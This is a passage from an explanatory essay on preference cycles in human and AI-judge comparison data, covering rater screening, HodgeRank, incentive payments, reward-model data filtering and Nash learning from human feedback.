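But the platform seems to have counted differently. *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, a longer account of the same method by Wu, Chen and colleagues, reports that careless runs mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.5. With six items, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cycles, so the share of triples without a cycle can't fall below 0.6.

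The scores make sense if the program looked for chains, where the rater preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether the rater also preferred A to C in each one. A transitive triple contains one chain, which passes. A cycle contains three, one starting from each item, and all fail. With *T* transitive triples and *C* cycles, the score is then *T*/(*T* + 3*C*).

| Cycles among six items | Share of triples without a cycle | Score by chains | Coin-flippers who do at least this well |
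|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 20.8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 39.8% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50.9% |

A rater who flips a coin for each pair averages five cycles, which gives a value of 0.5, about where the careless runs clustered. On this count, a cut-off of 0.8 allows only one cycle among six items and none among five, and corresponds to errors on about 8% of pairs instead of 28%. Anyone who uses the 0.8 cut-off needs to know which count it is based on.

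The stricter count makes random clicking a poor way to earn money. Only about 5% of random runs pass, compared with roughly 60% of all runs, so clicking at random would have to be about twelve times as fast as an ordinary run to pay better. Wu and colleagues found that suspicious participants took 2 to 3 seconds over their last few choices, while others took 5 to 10. With the lenient count, clicking three times as fast would have been enough, because random runs would pass 40% of the time and even a perfect pass rate is only 2.5 times that.

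The strict version also rejects many people who are trying. For six items and a rater who is equally likely to err on every pair, the chances of having at most one cycle are:

| Error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 73% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% |

### Failing because the clips are alike

Wu and colleagues ran four studies, each with six versions of a clip, and the share of runs they rejected varied a great deal:

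| What differed between the versions | Runs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Internet speech with different amounts of lost data | 135 | 26% |
| Video compressed in different ways | 300 | 27% |
| Music at six levels of MP3 compression | 262 | 49% |
| Video with two methods of hiding lost data | 397 | 54% |

Participants were probably not twice as careless about hidden data loss as about speech. Wu and colleagues took the low pass rate in the last study as a sign that the clips were hard to tell apart. In that study, laboratory workers passed 69% of the time and online participants about 35%. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to practice, since each laboratory worker had made about five times as many comparisons as each online participant.

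An attentive participant might see no difference between four of the six versions but get every other pair right. Guessing among those four produces at most one cycle, and so passes, 62.5% of the time. If five versions look the same, the chance of passing falls to 23%. An honest participant who fails this way goes unpaid because the researchers chose similar versions.

Wu and colleagues did test the cut-off against other signs of carelessness. They labelled a run untrustworthy if it contradicted the general opinion on any of the five most distinct pairs, or if the last two choices were too quick. A cut-off of 0.75 separated the two groups best, putting 97% of one and 86% of the other on the correct side. (With six items, requiring a score above 0.75 allows one cycle, exactly as 0.8 does.)

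Some of this agreement follows from how the label and the cut-off are defined. In each of the five most distinct of the 15 pairs, the two items will usually have at least two others ranked between them, so a single slip on one of these pairs usually creates at least two cycles. The participant then both gets the untrustworthy label and fails the cut-off. A participant who confuses first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth makes three errors but creates no cycles, and so passes with a perfect score.

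We should also ignore the average score of the runs that passed, which Chen and colleagues offer as evidence that the check works. It was at least 0.96 in every group, but a six-item run needs at least 0.86 to pass, and raters who chose at random and passed by luck would average 0.92. The agreement between laboratory and online quality scores is much better evidence.

### Perfect consistency without care

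Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could pass by giving consistently wrong answers. A rater of chatbot answers could pass more easily by always choosing the longer one, without reading them. This avoids cycles, as does always choosing the more confident answer. Repeating the comparisons a week later won't expose the shortcut either, because the rater will make the same choices.

Two participants in Birnbaum's 30-session experiment are a real example. They chose the worse gamble all 60 times they were shown an obvious pair, apparently because they went for the narrower range of prizes, but their 720 other choices were almost perfectly transitive. Any screen based on cycles or reversals would have ranked them among the best participants.

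An obvious pair reveals such a shortcut only when the shortcut leads to the worse option. In the later experiment with 260 students, 89 of the 220 whose answers were reliable usually chose the certain prize when one was available. An estimated 45% of this group truly preferred a certain $8 when it was the worse option, but at most 12% preferred the alternative when the certain prize was better. To catch raters who go by length, a project therefore needs obvious pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

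### What deleting inconsistent raters removes

Health economists had a similar argument about surveys in which people choose between treatments. Researchers had been deleting answers they considered irrational because the respondent turned down more of a good thing or seemed to base every choice on one attribute. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommend caution. They argue that deletion can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and weaken the statistical analysis, and that models with a random component may be able to handle such answers.

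These objections apply to deleting cycles too. Suppose 800 raters judge by accuracy alone and 200 weigh accuracy against clarity. If a screen removes a tenth of the first group and half of the second, the share of raters who care about clarity falls from 20% to 12%. A developer would then underestimate how much clarity matters to people.

Deleting only the cyclic triples, and keeping the raters, also distorts the results. If an attentive rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and judges three answers spaced one unit apart, they pick the worst answer over the best 12% of the time. In the triples that remain after deletion, that rate falls to 6%, because cycles often contain this mistake. Fitting the model to the remaining choices would put the best and worst answers 2.5 units apart instead of 2, which makes the rater look more certain than they are.

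Some answers that fail a test of rationality have good reasons behind them. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked people to think aloud as they completed a survey of this kind. The standard tests classified some people as irrational even though their spoken reasoning was sensible. Some had chosen an apparently worse option because they inferred something the survey hadn't stated, such as that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. Others let one attribute decide because they cared about it a great deal, not to save effort.

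Ryan and colleagues didn't test transitivity, so their study doesn't show how many cycles have good explanations. But the inferences they describe could easily produce such a cycle, as with the restaurant customer who took frog legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen.

### When a rater has judged only some of the pairs

Most projects can't count cycles for each rater because crowd workers rarely judge all three pairs in a triple, as in the study by Hui and Berberich. Checking triples can also miss cycles when the data is incomplete. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but never compares A with C or B with D, the four preferences form a cycle but there is no complete triple to check.

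A method called HodgeRank handles this by finding the scores that come closest to a set of comparisons and examining what they fail to explain. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the rater preferred *i* to *j*, and −1 if the rater preferred *j*. HodgeRank chooses scores *s* to minimise

$$\sum \big(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij}\big)^2,$$

adding up over all the comparisons made. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2013), in *Online HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Crowdsourceable QoE Evaluation*, explain that this splits the data into three parts: a global ranking, local inconsistency around triples, and global inconsistency around longer loops. In the loop of four, the best scores are all equal, and the whole of the data is global inconsistency.

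When a rater has judged every pair once, the unexplained part contains the same information as the count of circular triads. For *n* items and *d* cycles, it works out as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\binom{n}{3} + 8d\right].$$

For the dog with six foods and five cycles, 10 of the total of 15 is left over. A perfectly consistent dog would still have 3.3 left over, because recording each choice as 1 or −1 treats narrow and large wins alike, and no scores can make the gaps between every pair of foods equal.

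Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Evaluation for Quality of Experience in Crowdsourcing*, use the same idea to find suspicious comparisons. They give each comparison its own correction, $\gamma$, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum \big(s_i - s_j + \gamma_{ij} - Y_{ij}\big)^2 + \lambda \sum |\gamma_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalizes every correction, so when $\lambda$ is large, all the corrections are zero. As $\lambda$ falls, corrections appear first for the comparisons that fit the overall ranking worst. The researcher can drop those comparisons and recalculate the scores. Xu and colleagues suggest judging a rater by the percentage of that rater's comparisons that the method flags.

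The method was tested on 1,000 simulated comparisons among 16 items, with some reversed at random. With 10% reversed, a reversed comparison looked more suspicious than a correct one 99.9% of the time. This fell to 98% with 30% reversed and 78% with 45% reversed. At 50% the method did no better than chance, because the data then contained no information about the items' order.

These simulations assume that every rater shares one true order. In practice the method measures how far a rater departs from the group, not how often the rater is inconsistent. It could flag many comparisons from someone with unusual but transitive tastes.

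Xu and colleagues found such a disagreement in their own data. Seven raters preferred a version of a picture with a blocky background, and four preferred a blurred version, apparently depending on whether they looked at the foreground or the whole image. After the method removed the most suspicious 5% of comparisons, it ranked the blurred version higher. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people to judge carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred version. Removing the comparisons therefore improved the ranking, but the seven raters hadn't necessarily been careless. Xu and colleagues observe that disagreement due to different criteria remains as data accumulates, unlike disagreement due to noise, which disappears.

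We could avoid the problem by fitting scores to one rater's comparisons alone, but one rater rarely makes enough of them. The 186 people who judged these pictures each made about 124 comparisons across 15 sets of 16 images, or about eight of the 120 possible comparisons per set. If the pairs were chosen at random, fewer than one in five of a rater's sets would contain even one complete triple.

### Paying for answers that fit with other people's

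Transitivity can also give raters a reason to be honest when nobody can check their answers. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a payment that needs only one comparison from each person. Suppose a rater chooses A over B. The payment depends on how two other raters compared a third item, C, with each of them:

| C against B | C against A | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| C wins | A wins | +2 |
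| B wins | C wins | −2 |
| C wins | C wins | 0 |
| B wins | A wins | 0 |

The rater pays a penalty exactly when the three reports form a cycle, and gets the bonus when the opposite answer would have created one. If C beats both other items or loses to both, neither answer can create a cycle, and the payment is zero.

This works if raters have broadly similar opinions. A rater who finds A better than B has some evidence that A is good and B is bad. Other people are then more likely to prefer C to B than C to A, so the honest answer pays more on average. If everyone guesses, the average payment is zero. But if everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn as much as honest raters, because reversing every answer never turns a ranking into a cycle.

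Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, averaging each person's payment over 100 random trials. More than 75% made money when everyone answered honestly, compared with about 50% when everyone answered at random. This difference gives people a reason to answer honestly, but the payment is a poor test of any one rater, since up to a quarter of honest people earned nothing or lost money and about half of those answering at random made money. The 249 people were also unusually alike. They were women in their thirties and forties, mostly from the same part of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings.

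The payment can fail to reward honesty when opinions are polarised. Chen, Feng and Yu give the example of a phone buyer who wants the latest technology and may earn more by lying, because the payment depends on two people who want something cheap and reliable. If everyone else ranks three phones B, C, A, a rater who prefers A to B is penalised every time they say so, however consistent their own preferences are.

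### A procedure for one rater

A count of cycles is a cheap way to decide whose work deserves a closer look. Four further checks can help to find the cause:

1. **Compare the count with the difficulty of the items.** Fit scores to other raters' choices, simulate an attentive rater with those scores, and see how many cycles to expect. If many of the other raters were careless, the items will look closer than they are and the expected number will be too high.
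2. **Repeat the cyclic triples.** Mix them with other comparisons and swap the positions of the answers. Include some triples without cycles, because choices picked for looking wrong will tend to improve on a second attempt anyway.
3. **Add pairs with an obvious answer.** Some of them should work against likely shortcuts, such as choosing by length.
4. **Ask for judgements by criterion.** Have the rater grade the accuracy and clarity of each answer separately, and check whether some rule based on those grades predicts the rater's choices.

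Researchers already use checks like the second and third for ordinary ratings. In *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (2015), each person saw five of 43 pictures twice, and the researchers rejected anyone whose two ratings differed by more than a set amount on at least three of the five. They also included pictures whose quality they already knew.

To see how the checks work together, imagine three raters, Ann, Ben and Cara, who each compare every pair among six answers. Each rater's choices contain four cycles. Each scores 0.8 if we count the share of triples without a cycle, and 0.57 if we count by chains, so any cutoff on either score would pass all three or fail all three. None of them has significantly fewer cycles than we would expect from coin flips.

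Ann and Cara judged the same six answers. Other raters find these easy to tell apart, and neighbouring answers are two units apart on the Bradley–Terry scale. Ben judged six much closer answers, with neighbours half a unit apart. Suppose that each rater's four cycles involve nine different pairs, and that the project also gives each rater 20 obvious pairs.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
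| Cycles recorded | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cycles expected from the items' difficulty | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Choices changed on the nine repeated pairs | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Obvious pairs wrong, out of 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's four cycles need no special explanation, because an attentive rater would average about three on those answers. His cycles come from close comparisons, since he often changes his mind when he sees the pairs again but makes no mistakes on the obvious ones.

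Ann changes her mind as often as Ben does, so the repeats alone couldn't distinguish them. But the answers she compared were easy to tell apart, and she also got a fifth of the obvious pairs wrong, which suggests that her attention lapsed on about 40% of them. The number of obvious pairs matters because someone with Ann's error rate would get all of them right a third of the time if there were five, but only about 1% of the time if there were 20.

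Cara repeated all nine choices, which a guesser would have a 1 in 512 chance of doing. Her accuracy grades for the six answers rise from 1 to 6 as her clarity grades fall from 6 to 1. She chose the clearer answer whenever the accuracy grades were one point apart, and the more accurate answer otherwise. This threshold rule predicts all 15 of her choices, including the ones that form the four cycles.

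The last check is easy to abuse, because we can explain any cycle of three afterwards by inventing three criteria, as May did with intelligence, beauty and wealth. The check would be more convincing if Cara graded six new answers and we predicted her choices from the grades before asking her to compare the answers.

A rater whose preferences had changed between comparisons would show another pattern. The rater would usually give a consistent order when the project repeated a cyclic triple within a few minutes, and would rarely reverse a choice within the same session.

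A fourth rater, Dan, always picks the longer answer. He has no cycles, so a project that investigates only raters with high counts will never look at him. Repeating pairs wouldn't expose him either, because he would make the same choices again. Only pairs in which the longer answer is obviously worse would expose him, so every rater should get some of those, including raters with no cycles.

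## How cycles are treated in preference data for AI

Many datasets used to train AI contain no triple that one rater has judged in full, so one rater's cycles seldom appear in them.

### Why one rater's cycles rarely appear

Some projects ask a rater to rank several answers from best to worst, and then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and four triples, and none of the triples can be a cycle. If the rater's preferences form a cycle, the rater has to give up one of those preferences to produce a ranking, and the data won't show which.

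Ranking also hides carelessness, because even a random ranking of four answers produces six consistent pairs. A rater who instead flips a coin for each pair produces at least one cycle 62.5% of the time.

Other projects collect only two answers per prompt, so there are no triples to check. Even with three answers, a project that assigns each pair at random to one of 20 raters will give all three pairs to the same person for only one prompt in 400.

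Much of the data doesn't come from human raters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. People originally labelled at most about a million of them.

It is unclear how often one person's comparisons of chatbot answers form cycles, because neither the Skywork researchers nor the others discussed below report a rate for individual human raters. The six trained judges in the study by Carterette and colleagues produced cycles in about 1% of triples, but they were comparing search results.

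Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a related kind of inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

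Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report. They classed another 14, which involved answers with both strengths and weaknesses, as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave a score of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have noticed a different quality each time.

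A rater like this could produce a cycle when comparing such answers, because their preferences can change between comparisons. But the split between the two groups is partly a matter of definition, since Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by whether the content gives any plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that inconsistent scores for generic content were all non-attitudes therefore isn't independent evidence about the raters.

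### Keeping only the pairs that fit a reward model

Liu and colleagues at Skywork wanted to keep cycles and near ties from dominating the training of their reward models, so they had language models label pairs by how objective and how controversial the choice was. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, and they report that cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the rest.

They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and tested it on pairs that people had carefully checked. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for language models to relabel, guided by human-checked examples. For a pair it got right with 90% confidence, they retrieved only one similar pair. This concentrated the relabelling on pairs that a single scale reproduced poorly.

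The second stage handled tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model, which they call the gold model, only on the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the first reward model or the language-model judges. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

None of these steps looks for cycles, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many there were. But the second stage removes any cycles in the data. The gold model gives each answer one score, and the filter keeps only pairs that agree with those scores, so the remaining pairs can't contain a cycle. If the original data contained a cycle, the filter dropped at least one of its comparisons, whether the cycle came from a slip, a close call or a threshold rule.

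In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, filtering the labels raised the reward models' average benchmark score after eight rounds from 72 to 79. Reversing the labels that had failed the checks and adding those pairs back raised it to 83. When people reviewed a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

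These results are good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, but weaker evidence that nothing of value was lost, because most benchmarks of this kind also assume that one answer in each pair is better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators, who followed set guidelines for each pair, may not have captured minority preferences. The researchers also discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide which answer was better.

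Liu and colleagues had a practical reason to avoid conflicting labels. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn irrelevant features, such as the format of the text. They describe this finding as under-studied, but it suggests that leaving every conflict in the data can also cause problems.

### Deleting the comparisons that form cycles

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in the choices of AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. They had several models from 2025 compare every pair among four answers to a prompt, with ties allowed. The choices contained a cycle for 5% to 9% of prompts.

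If an AI judge is equally likely to err on every pair, those figures correspond to random errors on only 2% or 3% of pairs. But in one test where 6.7% of prompts had a cycle, the judge disagreed with the human choice on 14% of the pairs it decided. Most of those disagreements were probably either ones the judge would repeat or reversals of close pairs, which seldom create a cycle.

To remove cycles, Liu and colleagues rank the answers so that as few comparisons as possible conflict with the ranking, then delete the conflicting ones. Slater's measure is based on the same problem, which they solve approximately with a fast method. Each answer's reward is then its wins minus its losses in the remaining comparisons.

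In the boiler example, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The comparisons don't favour any one answer, so the method has to pick a starting point arbitrarily. If it puts A first, it deletes C's win over A and gives A a reward of 1, B 0 and C −1. If it puts B first, B gets 1, C gets 0 and A gets −1. Counting wins would have given all three the same reward.

Deletion makes more sense when other comparisons show which choice doesn't fit, as with the dog that took apple over meat. Liu and colleagues point out that a wrong choice between two answers far apart in the true order tends to create many cycles, while a correct choice is part of a cycle only if another choice in it is wrong. In their simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted comparisons were errors, compared with the 20% expected from random deletion.

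However, these simulations assume that the answers have a true order and that all errors are random. Liu and colleagues concede that real judges may weigh several qualities, such as accuracy and creativity, and that their method may then delete valid preferences. If a judge followed a threshold rule perfectly, every deletion would be a mistake.

The benefit in training was small. They trained a language model with rewards from an AI judge and measured how often its answers won on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts:

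| Treatment of the judge's comparisons | Score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins and leave cycles in | 51.6 | ±1.0 |
| Remove cycles by deleting choices at random | 51.6 | ±0.9 |
| Remove cycles by reversing choices | 51.0 | ±1.0 |
| Fit HodgeRank scores | 52.5 | ±1.0 |
| Delete the choices that conflict with the best order | 52.9 | ±1.1 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the low score for reversing choices as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty rather than firm but mistaken beliefs. But the differences in score are close to the normal variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about causes.

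The number of cycles also depends on how readily the judge declares a tie. Of the four sets of instructions tested in training, the one that led to the fewest cycles, in only 2.3% of prompts, also had the lowest accuracy, at 77%. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious instructions produce more ties, which leave fewer choices to form a cycle.

### Cycles that gather in a few documents

A single average can hide where the cycles occur. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. The table shows their results for coherence. One column shows how many documents would contain a cycle if every triple were equally likely to be a cycle, independently of the others.

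| Judge | Triples that were cycles | Documents with a cycle | Expected if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

Gupta and Kumar warn that the average cycle rate can be low even when up to half of the documents contain cycles, or two-thirds for some other criteria. But each document has 56 triples, so Llama's cycles would appear in roughly that share of documents if they were spread evenly. The Mistral model's cycles were much more concentrated. In its worst document, 30% of the triples were cycles, slightly more than coin flips would give on average.

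Cycles will cluster somewhat even if errors are scattered evenly, because one reversed choice among eight summaries can create up to six cycles. Gupta and Kumar suggest that the affected documents typically have summaries that differ only subtly, which would mean that most of the cycles come from close calls. Checking where cycles cluster would also be useful for human raters, since a rater whose cycles come from a few prompts probably has a different problem from one whose cycles are spread across all of them.

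They also tried removing cycles by reversing as few choices as possible. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking closer to human ratings for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the other two. They conclude that the cycles were scattered noise. But when only a few triples are cycles, there is little to correct whatever their cause, so the result doesn't rule out other explanations.

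Repeating the comparisons would be more informative. Pokharel and colleagues recommend counting cycles and also measuring how much a judge's ranking changes between runs, because the two can differ. A judge could repeat the same cycle in every run, or produce a different ranking each time without any cycles. In their tests on housing and emergency care, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings changed the least between runs.

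### Training on preferences that contain cycles

Developers can also keep the cycles by using a model that takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. Because the model doesn't have to give either answer a score, it can predict that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

The difficulty is deciding what to train the language model to do, since there is no top score to aim for. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to Munos and colleagues, treats the problem as a game between two language models. Let π be a policy, meaning a language model's probabilities of giving each possible answer. The goal is a policy π* such that, for every other policy π,

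$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\, y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \pi^*}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The left side is the probability that an answer from π* beats an answer from π, and the right side is the probability of the reverse. If there are no ties, the two add up to 1, so the condition means that π* wins at least half the time against any opponent.

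Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. A policy that always gives A will lose to one that always gives C, and every other fixed answer has an opponent that beats it too. The solution is to give A one-seventh of the time, B two-sevenths and C four-sevenths. Against an opponent that always gives A, this policy wins half of the comparisons in which it also gives A, 10% of those in which it gives B and 70% of those in which it gives C:

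$$\tfrac{1}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.1) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.7) = 0.5.$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C. If one answer beats every other more than half the time, the policy always gives that answer instead of mixing.

Nash learning avoids forcing a cycle into a ranking, but it doesn't identify the cycle's source. If the comparisons come from many people, the probabilities may contain a majority cycle that no individual holds. If one rater's cycle came from a few errors, the policy will mix answers because of those errors. Mixing may also give two people different answers to the same question, which is hard to justify when one answer is more accurate.

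The Skywork researchers suggest that others could use their curated data to train models that allow cyclic preferences. But the second-stage filter had already removed cycles from the pairs that passed it, so such a model could learn little about cycles from those pairs.

### Several orders in one language model

Cycles in a language model's choices may instead come from a mixture of transitive orders. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, using four wordings and presenting the two items in both orders.

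Their first test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, then

$$P(xz) \ge \max\big(P(xy),\, P(yz)\big).$$

Any model that scores each item and adds independent noise of the same kind to every score satisfies this condition. Chawla and colleagues measured how far, on average, the choices fell short of it, and compared this with simulated choices in which each probability depended only on the gap between two items' scores. In nearly all cases, they rejected the explanation that the choices came from a single order with independent noise. The language models still violated the condition when the wording and the order of presentation stayed fixed.

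This doesn't rule out a single fixed order with errors. The person in Birnbaum's example who always holds the order X, Y, Z, but errs on 10%, 10% and 30% of choices, also violates the condition, because 70% is less than 90%. A language model with one fixed order could also violate it if some pairs are unusually confusing. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several orders from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

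Their second step was to fit a mixture. In each comparison, the language model uses order *k* with probability $\pi_k$. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model with that order's scores, $\theta$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

To check that the extra orders weren't fitting noise, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did, with the largest gains for the half-lives and the runaway car.

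The comparison was between several orders and one order, and did not include a rule that produces true cycles. The triangle inequality would help to distinguish such a rule from a mixture of orders, because no mixture of orders can violate it.

A coherent order needn't be sensible. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but it is third in two of the orders fitted to one DeepSeek model, which together account for 41% of the model's choices about cities. In the main order, it is 41st out of 50. The mixture may describe the model's choices well, but in this task the orders represent different mistakes, not different values.

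### What pairs can't reveal about types of rater

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices about the runaway car and found three orders. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. These choices came from many people, so they can't show whether each person held one order or moved between several.

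There is a general obstacle to learning this from pairs. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the hidden types of rater in a population, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A small example shows why:

| | Half of the raters | The other half | Share who prefer x to y, y to z, and x to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | x, y, z | z, y, x | 50%, 50%, 50% |
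| Second population | y, x, z | z, x, y | 50%, 50%, 50% |

If each rater judges only one pair, the two populations produce identical data, however many raters there are. But they disagree about which answer is a good compromise, because everyone in the first ranks y in the middle and everyone in the second ranks x there.

In this example, knowing how the same person judged two pairs is enough to tell the two populations apart. Everyone who prefers x to y also prefers y to z in the first population, but prefers z to y in the second. A ranking and a full set of pairwise comparisons from one rater both provide this information, but the comparisons can also reveal cycles.

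Without such links, a statistician has to rely on assumptions about the form of the orders. Chawla and colleagues assume a Bradley–Terry model within each order, and they reliably recovered up to four orders in simulations. But they simulated the data from the same model, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the assumption were wrong.

### Collecting data that can separate the causes

A project doesn't need to change how it collects all its data. It could set aside a small sample of prompts with three answers each and record more about those comparisons:

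| What to collect | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| All three pairs from one rater, under an anonymous ID | One rater's cycle from disagreement between raters |
| The same pairs again in the same session | Errors from settled preferences |
| The same pairs again in a later session, with the time of each choice | A stable cycle from changing preferences |
| A version of the task that allows ties | Close calls from clear preferences |
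| Pairs with an obvious answer | Carelessness from close calls |
| Separate grades for each criterion | A rule that weighs several criteria from an unexplained cycle |

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend asking about equivalent items in different words, to see whether a rater is responding to the wording or the meaning. They warn that consistency checks won't reveal every problem. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, both may be consistent while answering different questions. Finding and fixing this mismatch would require interviews with raters or clearer instructions.

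In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may have been more careful, or they may have seemed consistent because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If a project marks excluded comparisons instead of deleting them, other researchers can check which explanation is right.

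Judging 1,000 triples twice takes 6,000 comparisons. The Skywork researchers estimate that each human-annotated pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70, and their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, the comparisons would take that team two to three weeks and cost a modest $600 to $4,200.

Raters with fixed rankings and a 10% error rate would repeat the same cycle in only about seven of those triples. If raters repeated cycles in many more triples than that, and seldom reversed a choice on any of the pairs, it would be good evidence that some people's preferences among chatbot answers form cycles.
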